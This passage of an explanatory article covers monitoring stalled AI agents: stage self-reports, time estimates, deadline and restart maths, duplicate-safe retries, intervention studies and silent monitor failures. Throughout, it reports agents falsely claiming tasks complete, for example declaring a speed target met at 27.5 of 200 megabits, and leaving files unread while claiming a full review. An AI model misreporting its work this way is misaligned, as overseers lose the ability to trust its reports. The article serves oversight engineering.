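GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were also right more than 90% of the time before anything had changed, so they had trouble only in the middle of the task. Five models did worst at that stage. Of their readable but wrong labels there, 82% to 90% named a stage the task had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too soon. A monitor that treats an unchanged label as a stall would raise many false alarms with these models. Waiting for a second report wouldn't help much, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled every mid-task message wrongly in two-thirds of the conversations that had at least two such messages.

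The newer models make the opposite mistake after completion. Every wrong label that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra gave at that point named an earlier stage. Astra did not report completion on any of the 18 messages sent after it had passed a customer to a human, or on any of the 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed the fix. It labelled 65 of the remaining 75 (87%) correctly.

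Astra's caution seems sensible, because a customer's phone can start working before the agent can know that it has. Reporting "completed" late adds a few messages to the conversation, while reporting it too early leaves the customer without help. The 48.1% makes Astra look worse than an operator would probably find it.

The result also depends on how software reads the labels. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, so the original parser scored it 0% for every stage. The table gives the scores for Astra and Sol after the researchers removed the wrapper.

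τ²-bench also has a mode without a customer, in which the model itself declares the task done. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks in this mode and GPT-5.5 on 30. A zero doesn't prove that the model made a false claim, but in at least one run it did. The connection had to reach 200 megabits per second, the measured speed was 27.5, and the model declared the task done.

### The scripted test

Real conversations reach some stages more often than others, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a test with 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. Each scenario has five checkpoints with a fixed history. At four of them the model should report its stage, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. Seven models went through every checkpoint 20 times for each combination of two label formats and three versions of the instructions. This produced 50,400 checkpoint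 runs, but they heavily repeat only 12 scenarios.

In one example, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting and should now report that the task is still in progress. It can fail by notifying the participants without reporting first, by replying without a progress label, by garbling the label, or by giving the wrong one.

At this checkpoint, with one step done, the seven models reported correctly between 0% and 34.5% of the time. Once the task was finished, the range was 54.4% to 97.9%. Most of the failures were missing reports, often because the model had gone straight to the next tool call. Wrong labels, the main problem on τ²-bench, made up at most 13.6% of outcomes at any checkpoint.

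An agent that notifies the participants without reporting has broken the rule but made progress. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stalled, and even weaker evidence that the work is done.

The researchers tried several fixes, none of which generally closed the gap.

- **Telling the model the true stage** closed at most a sixth of the gap in the six models where the gap was clear. Not knowing the stage can't be the main reason for the missing reports.
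- **A reminder at the end of the history** cut omitted labels at the two checkpoints where the model could act from 25.4% to 16.6%. The share of tool calls made in place of a report hardly changed (48.1% before, 49.7% after).
- **Turning on the model's reasoning** changed the rate of correct reports before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, in models with gaps of 52 to 88 points.
- **Asking about the stage in a separate request** gave the right answer 98% of the time when the model had left out the label. But the right answer was "needs information" in all 2,654 cases, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. When models had wrongly claimed completion, the researchers asked 820 times and got the same wrong answer 820 times.

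Making the reports worse was much easier. In one test, the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same step was still undone. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over. If the shop's refund and shipping agents both use the word that way, each can report a ticket as completed while the customer is still waiting.

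### Letting the harness decide

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of ending a run, with 576 runs of each. When the harness stopped a run because the label was missing or read "completed", agents finished 40.8% of tasks. Missing labels ended 22.7% of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. When the harness instead stopped a run because the agent made no tool call, agents finished 53.8%. In most of the unfinished runs, the agent wrote a message when it should have called a tool, which handed control back to a user who had nothing to add.

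In a third arrangement, the harness checked the state of the task and sent the agent a message to continue if work remained. Agents then finished 81.1% of tasks. The message also allowed them to fill in missing details with default values, as the user's messages did in the other two arrangements. Without this permission, agents finished 40.8% of tasks, so having the harness decide whether the agent should continue isn't enough if the agent still lacks something it needs.

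The researchers don't attribute the whole difference to the stopping rule, because the label-based arrangement also had extra instructions. They don't rank the models, since each result is for a model with particular settings, and they don't infer anything about what a model represents internally. They conclude that a stage report is useful diagnostic evidence, but unsafe as the only basis for stopping when the harness can work out the stage from reliable records.

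### Judging time

An agent's estimate of how long it has been working is also a self-report. Carlini's agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 (from early 2026), would spend hours on tests if left alone, and Carlini's explanation was that Claude "can't tell time". A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from what it reads, such as timestamps in a log.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer models on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Each agent was asked to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and was timed from outside. In separate tests, agents had to predict how long a task would take, or say afterwards how long it had taken. The "typical miss" in the table is the factor by which the time was off, so 2× means twice or half the right figure.

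| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when working for a set time | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Typical miss when predicting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical miss afterwards, without time cues | 2.6× | 5.4× | 2.6× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When given 16 times as much time for the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. Astra came close to the requested time but was no better than Fable at predicting how long a task would take.

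Most of the predictions were too high (63% of Fable's and 83% of Sol's). A harness that based its time limits on them would usually detect a stall late.

Estimating elapsed time in hindsight was much easier when the agent could see timestamps. In this part of the study, which covered only 23 tasks, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with timestamps, and it grew fivefold when the researchers removed them. Carlini's remark still holds in that these models need to be shown the time, but adding it to every tool result is simple.

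An agent can end on time and still have stalled. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, leaving out simple questions. In 11 the agent was still working near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. The instruction to work for a "full" period encourages this. Sleeping may have had little effect on scores, since they were the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks with the longest period as with the shortest. But OWE-Bench reports the share of time an agent used, which doesn't show how much of that time it spent working.

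### Claims and effects

The simplest way to check an agent's report is to see whether anything changed. Grynets and colleagues, who built the database migration agent, also tested agents on 49 simulated office tasks involving support tickets, wiki pages and email. They counted the runs that changed nothing and how many of those ended with the agent claiming the work was done.

| Model | Runs that changed nothing, out of 49 | Of those, claimed success | Failed tool calls |
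|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 made about equally little progress, but GPT-5.5 nearly always reported this. Ranking the models by error rate per call would put them in almost the reverse of the correct order, because the only failed tool calls came from Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the most done and made no false claims.

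These are older models, each task was run only once, and the count of claims is rough and may include answers that only mention past events. More changes aren't always better. Sonnet, for example, created 13 wiki pages nobody asked for. In 15 tasks, the agent needed a contact address that no tool could supply, so sending no email may have been the only honest outcome.

The migration project shows the same gap between reported and real progress over time. Between two full runs, the number of units the agent accepted as correct rose by 21, from 93 to 114. Checks against a real Oracle database showed that the number demonstrably correct rose by only 10, from 98 to 108 out of 216.

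The agent accepted 114 units and 108 were actually correct, but these totals are close because errors in both directions partly cancel. Of the 114 accepted units, 25 were wrong or impossible to verify, which leaves 89. The agent had marked the other 19 correct units as failed because they raised an error, but the original code raises the same error on Oracle. The agent didn't rely only on the model's own report, since a unit also had to pass the agent's automatic checks to count as accepted.

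Other studies find false claims in newer agents too. Advani (2026) studied agents that explicitly signal completion on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The agents had claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. This rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models and was higher on easy tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

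### Reporting that nothing is there

An agent's report that no tickets are waiting is particularly risky, because an agent that looked in the wrong place can make the same report just as confidently. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tested such claims using the records of a simulated company. For each question, the software lists the places an agent has to check before it can say that something doesn't exist, then compares that list with the log of what the agent opened.

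In one case, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether anyone had created a certain page on the Confluence wiki involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March. The agent answered no and named a different page by someone else. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt then asked two other language models to grade the answer. They gave it 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

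This shows that a second model can't verify a search by reading a description of it. It isn't a fair test of what a model could do with the log, because the graders didn't have it.

Across all 39 questions of this kind, the agent's answers averaged 0.359 when it could search the records and 0.487 when it had no access to them. With one model and so few questions, the difference could be chance, but searching clearly didn't make the answers reliable. For the shop, the harness should read the queue length itself and accept "no tickets" from the agent only if the queue is empty.

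### What the reports are still good for

A self-report can help explain a stall that an outside signal has already detected. Suppose the alarm for the oldest waiting ticket goes off. The harness prompts the agent to say what it is waiting for and which records it last opened, and the agent replies that the warehouse hasn't confirmed order 8810. An engineer can check that in a minute, much faster than reading through 60 tool calls. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer loses only that minute, because the alarm stays on until the customer has a reply.

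It is still unclear how often such explanations are right. Wang and colleagues tested stage labels, which are much simpler. Asking the agent for details that someone can check, such as an order number or a file name, is therefore better than asking whether everything is going well.

The shop can reasonably raise an alarm on "I'm stuck" alone, since the worst result is an unnecessary look at a healthy run. "Finished" should only trigger the output check described earlier. If that check finds no refund, asking the agent again is unlikely to help, judging by the 820 repeated wrong answers. The harness should send the ticket back to the queue with the failed check attached.

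## Choosing a deadline and responding to a stall

Most of the signals described so far can trigger an alarm only after someone sets a time limit, and the best limit depends on how much harm late detection and false alarms cause. The harness or a person then has to respond to the alarm, and a bad response can do more damage than waiting.

### Late detection and false alarms

Suppose the shop's agent also investigates damage claims, which take longer than ordinary tickets. The median healthy claim takes 10 minutes. The times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of those logarithms, *σ*, is 1, so a few claims take far longer than most. The chance that a healthy claim takes more than *T* minutes is

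1 − Φ(ln(*T*/10)/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Out of every 1,000 claims, 10 stall and will never finish.

| Deadline | Healthy claims flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13.6% | 135 | 10 | 7% |
| 60 minutes | 3.7% | 36 | 10 | 22% |
| 120 minutes | 0.65% | 6 | 10 | 61% |

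With a 60-minute deadline, more than 96% of healthy claims trigger no alarm, but most alarms are still false because healthy claims outnumber stalled ones by 99 to 1. If the shop improves its agent until only one claim in 1,000 stalls, the same deadline will produce about 37 false alarms for each true one. As stalls become rarer, a larger share of alarms will therefore be false unless someone also lengthens the deadline.

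### What the best deadline depends on

Suppose each minute that a stalled claim waits costs the shop 10 cents, and each needless restart costs $2. With a 60-minute deadline, 1,000 claims cost $60 in waiting and $72 in needless restarts, for a total of $132. A 30-minute deadline costs $299, and a 120-minute deadline costs $133.

The cheapest deadline lies between 60 and 120 minutes. Let *s* be the number of stalled claims, *h* the number of healthy ones, *w* the cost of a minute's wait, *k* the cost of a needless restart and *f* the probability density of healthy times. Extending the deadline by a minute costs *sw* in extra waiting and saves about *hk* · *f*(*T*) in restarts, so at the best deadline

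*sw* = *hk* · *f*(*T*).

Here that gives a deadline of 83 minutes and a total cost of $117. If a needless restart cost 50 cents, the best deadline would be about 51 minutes, and at $10 it would be about 135 minutes. The deadline less than triples when the cost of a restart rises 20-fold, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough.

How much a needless restart costs depends on why the claim is slow. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, studied programs whose running time is partly luck, so that each restart draws a new, independent time. If the program restarts every *t* minutes until it finishes, its average total time is

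*t*(1 − *p*)/*p* + *m*,

where *p* is the chance that a run finishes within *t*, and *m* is the average length of the runs that do. A healthy claim in the example takes 16.5 minutes on average without restarts. Restarting every 17 minutes would reduce this to 14.7, if restarts were free. Lorenz found that restarts gain very little when *σ* is below about 0.8.

On the same assumption, a healthy claim that has already run for an hour needs another 37 minutes on average, while a new attempt would take 16.5, so the "needless" restart would save time. But if the claim is slow because the agent has to contact three carriers, the next attempt will be slow too, and a harness that restarts it every 17 minutes may never finish it. The shop can find out whether slowness more often comes from the claim or from the particular attempt by running 20 slow claims a second time.

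In either case, runs that can stall forever need a deadline, because without one their average completion time is infinite. *Efficiency of a Stochastic Search with Punctual and Costly Restarts* (2016) shows that restarting at a fixed time can make the average finite, and that no random restart schedule beats the best fixed time.

### Timing the gap and separating task types

The shop can get fewer false alarms and faster detection by timing the gap since the last progress signal instead of the whole claim. Suppose long claims take longer mainly because they have more steps. Suppose also that an average claim has 13 gaps between progress signals, and that the gaps are lognormal with a median of one minute and a *σ* of 0.7. About one healthy gap in 2,000 then exceeds 10 minutes. The 990 healthy claims contain 12,870 gaps, so a 10-minute limit gives about six false alarms, as few as the 120-minute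 deadline. The alarm comes 10 minutes after progress stops, provided that only progress signals, and not other activity, reset the timer.

Setting deadlines by task type also reduces false alarms without lengthening the average wait. Suppose half of the claims are simple and take a median of 5 minutes, and the other half are complicated and take a median of 20. If *σ* is 0.72 within each group, the claims together have about the same median and spread as before. Deadlines of 30 minutes for simple claims and 120 for complicated ones give about six false alarms, and a stalled claim waits 75 minutes on average if both kinds stall equally often. A single 75-minute deadline gives the same average wait but about 16 false alarms, nearly all of them on complicated claims.

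### Five responses

The harness can respond to a stall in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Response | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The whole run | Nothing |
| Replan | The history, including any mistaken beliefs | The current plan |
| Fresh context | Files and saved notes | The conversation |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The state saved before the mistake | Everything the agent did afterwards, except outside effects |
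| Hand-over to a person | The work so far and the log | The agent's control of the task |

A **hint** is a message such as "You have already read this file; use the copy above." *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that gives such hints to coding agents. A second model reads the agent's log at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, the harness adds a hint, which the user doesn't see, to the conversation. Loops appeared in 5.2% of the runs in a five-week sample.

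A language model read the 15 steps after a single hint and classified 91% of runs as recovered. A run counted as recovered if the agent stopped the misbehaviour and made progress, whether or not it finished the task. The figure excludes runs that got more than one hint, about 80% of which recovered, and there was no comparison with agents that got no hints. A 15-day trial that split live traffic in half is better evidence. In that trial, hints reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session and the number of times engineers had to step in.

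**Replanning** means asking the agent for a new approach. It suits an agent that has the facts right but has chosen a poor approach. An agent that wrongly believes the warehouse has confirmed an order will probably base its next plan on the same belief.

With a **fresh context**, a new conversation starts from the original instructions and whatever the agent saved to files. Macedo describes the purest version, the Ralph loop, which repeats the same prompt in a new conversation every turn and keeps all progress in files. Starting fresh removes mistaken conclusions that exist only in the old conversation. The harness should save a list of failed approaches, or the new run may repeat them. It should not save the agent's untested conclusions as facts.

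**Restarting from a checkpoint** also restores files and other local state, so it can repair damage that would remain after restarting with only a fresh context. The checkpoint has to predate the mistake, which may have happened long before the alarm. Restoring it can't undo external actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

**Handing over to a person** is appropriate when the agent lacks a permission it needs or the task requires a decision the agent isn't allowed to make. The handover message should state the last confirmed progress, what the agent is waiting for, and every external action it has taken. Without the list of actions, the person may, for example, repeat a refund that has already gone through.

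If the agent can still read a message, it makes sense to start with the mildest response. A hung call can't receive a hint, so the harness has to cancel the call first. If the same stall returns after a hint, repeating the hint is unlikely to help, and the harness should use a stronger response.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

A restart can do harm if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose it requests a $40 refund and the connection drops before the response arrives. The refund may have gone through, so if the new run requests it again, the customer may receive $80.

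*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models in this situation by letting an action succeed but withholding the reply. When the harness simply retried, the outside effect happened more than once in 512 of 960 trials (53%).

Checking whether an action has already taken effect before retrying it often prevents duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. Six leading models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated 0.5% of the actions whose confirmation had been lost, because they usually checked first. But when the original request was still on its way, they duplicated 56%. For example, an agent checked for a refund, found none, and sent a second request before the original arrived.

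Li proves that without a known limit on the delay, no policy based only on checking can always resend lost requests and never create duplicates. Suppose the agent always resends within *T* minutes if the request was lost. If the request is instead late by more than *T* plus the time a completed action takes to become visible, the agent sees the same thing and resends, which creates a duplicate. The argument resembles the one for why a slow process can't be distinguished from a dead one.

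Waiting longer before checking improves results, but slowly. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes gave the correct result in 67% of episodes. Waiting an hour raised this to 84%, but the average episode then took 50 minutes.

The better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if it receives the key again. When Li's simulated services accepted keys for every such action, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With the long delays, keys attached by the harness gave the correct result in 94% of episodes, which took 1.5 minutes on average.

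When agents sent a late request again with its original key, none of 432 attempts created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from requests first sent without a key, or from agents that invented a new key for the retry. A restarted agent may also word its request differently, which would change any key computed from the wording. The harness should build the key from the task, such as "refund for claim 2207, item 1", and store it outside the agent's context.

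Keys work only if the service supports them. In Sah and colleagues' test, adding keys to every request reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. On those three, duplicates fell to zero. If a service doesn't accept keys and the outcome is unclear, handing over to a person is safer than trying again. The agent is a poor judge of whether it has created a duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

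### When a response does more good than harm

An alarm can be accurate and still lead to a harmful response. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition. Let *p* be the share of tasks that would fail without a response, *r* the share of those that the response rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The response raises the success rate only if *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*, which is the same as

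*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

For the shop, *p* is the share of alarms where the claim has actually stalled. Suppose a restart rescues 60% of stalled claims and ruins 20% of healthy ones, so the threshold for *p* is 25%. With the 60-minute deadline, the restarts rescue six claims and ruin about seven. With the 120-minute deadline, they still rescue six but ruin only one.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict failures and had the harness either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. The predictor was very good (AUROC 0.94), but acting on its predictions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38% on questions that require facts from several articles, while another model lost almost nothing. On household tasks where the agent nearly always failed, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

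They recommend estimating *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 tasks before switching on automatic responses. This should catch a large drop like the 26-point one. It's less useful for small effects, because *d* is estimated from successes, and an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of every 50 tasks.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured directly how intervening rescues or harms a run. They copied a run at the moment of decision, gave one copy an updated view of its surroundings, and let the other continue without it. They trained a rule to intervene only when the likely benefit outweighed the risk. The rule raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% in 300 test runs, a net gain of nine successes, and never intervened in runs whose information was already correct. Seven of those nine came from runs in which the agent had received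 badly outdated information.

### Do responses end the stall?

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about this. In November, Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", reported on 95 failed runs by groups of agents. An agent or tool had flagged a deviation in 29 of them (31%). There was a response in 34 runs, some of which had no clear flag. Four of these responses removed part of the mistaken state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in another form.

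They also used a language model to judge from the logs whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and a restart would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments.

In October, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, reported much better results. Sentry is software that runs beside an agent and works as follows:

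1. At each step, it examines the current action and the last five cycles of reasoning, action and result.
2. If the action is invalid, it asks the agent for a corrected one.
3. If the agent is looping, stalled or reasoning from claims it hasn't checked, Sentry diagnoses the problem and retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It uses them to write advice for the next step.
4. It reads the next ten cycles to judge whether the agent has recovered, without seeing the task's score.
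5. If the agent has recovered, it saves a new lesson.

The agent never sees the full list of lessons. Ji and colleagues found that keeping the list permanently visible lowered scores, because the agent applied lessons to problems it didn't have.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best of four rival systems | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (average reward, 0 to 1) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
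| SWE-bench Lite (software problems solved) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (website steps completed) | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

Sentry resolved 81.7% of the 939 failures it detected. The rate was highest for invalid actions, at 92.6%. It was 64.0% for stalls and loops, and only 34.0% on the software problems.

Ji and colleagues also split each of 200 runs into two copies at the moment of advice and gave the advice to only one. Agents recovered in 60.5% of the copies with advice and 33.5% of those without it. The advised copy got a better final score in 74 pairs, the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25, so advice that helped on average still left about one run worse off for every three it improved.

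The apparent conflict comes mainly from how the researchers chose their cases. Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, and in each they traced the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the failure. If a response had fully repaired a mistake, that mistake could hardly have caused the failure, so the study would have traced a different one. Their result of zero out of 34 was therefore almost inevitable, and it doesn't measure how often responses succeed. They also mention 11 runs in which human reviewers had blamed an earlier error than they did, and in most of these the agents had repaired that earlier error.

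The studies also define success differently. Sentry counts a failure as resolved if the agent stops the bad pattern and makes sensible progress for a while. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether the mistaken belief was gone. Sentry's advice also includes a diagnosis with evidence from the log, while many of the failed groups had only told themselves to try again.

Sentry was tested with two open models, one of them small, and the same model served as agent, detector and judge. Human reviewers who checked samples agreed with 86% of Sentry's decisions about whether to intervene and 82% of its judgments about recovery. Running the agent with Sentry used 54% more tokens than running the agent alone. Sentry's most important part was the check on whether a response is needed. Without that check, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below the unassisted agent's score.

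### When failover removes healthy capacity

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows the harm false alarms can do at scale. AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads traffic over many machines, and a separate system checks their health and takes failing ones out of service.

The stalled lease manager delayed network settings that morning, so new machines came into service before receiving them. Some health checks failed on healthy machines. The next check often passed, so the system kept removing machines and putting them back.

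The switching put extra load on the health-check system and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered a stronger response, automatic failover, which took capacity out of service across a whole group of data centres. Some customers' applications no longer had enough machines for their traffic, and connections failed.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 PM. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

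The shop needs a similar limit. If it runs ten agents, the harness might restart at most two in any 15 minutes. When six appear to stall at once, they probably share a cause, so the harness should stop restarting agents and alert a person. The harness could also require an agent to pass several checks before returning it to service, so that agents switch in and out of service less often.

### The people who review alarms

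Sending every alarm to a person avoids mistakes from automated responses but takes up that person's time. Suppose a reviewer on the shop's staff has time to investigate 20 alarms per 1,000 claims. The 60-minute deadline produces 46 alarms, and if the reviewer picks 20 of them at random, about four will be real stalls. The 120-minute deadline produces only 16 alarms, so the reviewer can investigate them all and find all ten stalls.

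Reviewers may also take alarms less seriously after many false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Their article is a commentary, and the figure doesn't show that false alerts cause the burnout or measure how many stalls a tired reviewer of AI agents would miss.

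Extra attention may not be enough if reviewers look at the wrong things. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a fault.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring most closely where a failure would do the most harm. The shop might page someone at once about a stalled refund but leave a stalled product description for a daily list. It should also record whether each alarm was correct. If the share of correct alarms is too low to justify the response, the deadline is too short or the response is too drastic.

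## When the monitor itself stops working

Every alarm described so far depends on a running program, which can stall like any other. When it does, the operator gets no alarms, just as when everything is fine.

A quiet period is stronger evidence that the monitor has died if the alarm normally goes off often. Suppose the shop's stall alarm goes off at random about twice a week, counting false alarms, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has died. A working monitor would stay quiet for four weeks with probability e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, so after four quiet weeks the chance that the monitor is dead rises to about 97%. If the alarm normally goes off once a year, the same four weeks leave the 1% almost unchanged. An alarm for a rare failure can therefore be dead for a long time before anyone has reason to suspect it.

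### Eight weeks of one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of monitors that stop working around an AI agent. It covers silent failures, during which every automated check still reports no problems.

The system is a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers its owner on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect notes and write digests. Wu built and operates it with Claude as a coding assistant, but the system itself runs on other models. It has 4,286 unit tests, which automatically test individual pieces of code, and 827 checks of whether its setup follows specified rules.

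Twenty-two incidents between 9 April and 2 June qualified for the study. Each reached the live system, went on for some time while every automated indicator stayed green, and received a full investigation.

### Checks that ran no code

The program that ran the 827 checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but for 67 of them the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for those 67 checks and, because this raised no error, recorded them as passes.

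The audit's summary had a separate fault. It counted only results marked "fail", so it missed checks that crashed, and the audit printed that all the rules held.

In another incident, an automatic tool added a validation step to eight scripts but left out a line the step needed. The step crashed in all eight. A guard meant to keep the scripts running then skipped the validation, and every test passed. Wu had fixed the same kind of omission in one place two days earlier.

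A check runner can easily prevent much of this by treating an empty check as an error and printing how many checks passed, failed, crashed or never ran. In this system, the four counts would have to add up to 827.

### A dead watchdog and a job nobody scheduled

One of the system's watchdogs was down for seven days. Its script used a standard text-processing tool, and the Mac version of that tool stops when it meets an invalid character. The script was set to exit on any error, so one invalid character stopped it, and no other program was monitoring it. The watchdog now updates a small file as it runs, and an independent job checks the file's age.

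A watchdog's alarm for its own crashes also failed on a Mac, although everything had worked on the Linux machine used for development. The Mac's old version of the command shell doesn't apply such alarms inside functions unless a particular option is on.

Wu and Claude wrote, tested and deployed a new daily analysis job and entered it in the system's list of jobs, but it never ran. The last step, adding a line to the scheduler, depended on someone remembering it. One checking program looked for only one of two possible warnings. Another reported success even when the scheduler had rejected a change. The missing job produced no log to search for errors.

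The system now compares its list of jobs with the scheduler's actual contents. The comparison program could also edit the scheduler, and a bug made it add the same duplicate entry three times. During an audit, the program now reports differences without changing the scheduler.

### The heartbeat file

One incident began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was using the file for notes, but the surrounding software reserved that name for a control file. Any text in the file switched on a mode in which the model had to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages so that routine heartbeats wouldn't bother the user.

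For 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the acknowledgement, and the software deleted each reply. Every component was working as designed. The per-call error rate and the number of model replies would both have looked normal. Counting the messages that reached WhatsApp would have exposed the failure. The software now blocks the agent from writing to reserved files.

### When the error becomes content

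In some incidents, the system raised no alarm and sent output that looked normal. A nightly job sent a malformed request, got an error back, and stored the error message where its notes should have been. The model that summarised the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its owner as a routine digest.

This digest arrived on time and was well formed, so neither a freshness alarm nor an output check would have caught the failure. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". The main fix was to send error messages to a separate output stream, which took a single operator in the script.

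The longest incident lasted 60 days and involved backups to an external disk. The operating system blocked the scheduled job from accessing the disk, and did the same to the diagnostic tools meant to find the cause. The tools returned empty results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. The tools now record "access denied" as a separate result.

An alarm can also arrive but be of little use. An evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was that a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The original error contained that information, but three layers of software had each discarded part of it.

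### What the 22 incidents show

Wu reports silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. Noticing a problem typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the failures, typically because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived.

An audit of the first 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them and could have given partial warning of only two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of problem. Wu judged that checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from happening again, counting any check that gave at least half protection.

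The selection of incidents makes the zero out of 15 almost inevitable, because a problem that a check caught in advance would not have become a silent incident and entered the study. The same selection explains why unit tests caught almost none of these failures, and it raises the share that people noticed. The 13 out of 15 is a judgment by the people who wrote the new checks, not a count of failures those checks have stopped.

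The study covers one system. Its two operators, Wu and Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The study omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest silence could exceed 60 days. The study is best used as a collection of mechanisms, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems.

Broader figures are weak evidence too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but these range from invented legal citations to faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office. In a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, 52% of people who build agents reported learning of failures from customer complaints. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that serves language models, points out that silent failures are scarce in incident records partly because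 nothing flags them.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose control room alarms had failed earlier that afternoon.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it and overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, but operators relied on alarms to direct their attention and didn't know the alarms had stopped. When a neighbouring company called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly failed, FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and its operator dismissed the report.

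At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over automatically, but the alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received automatic pages and restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought the repair had worked. The alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't check with the control room.

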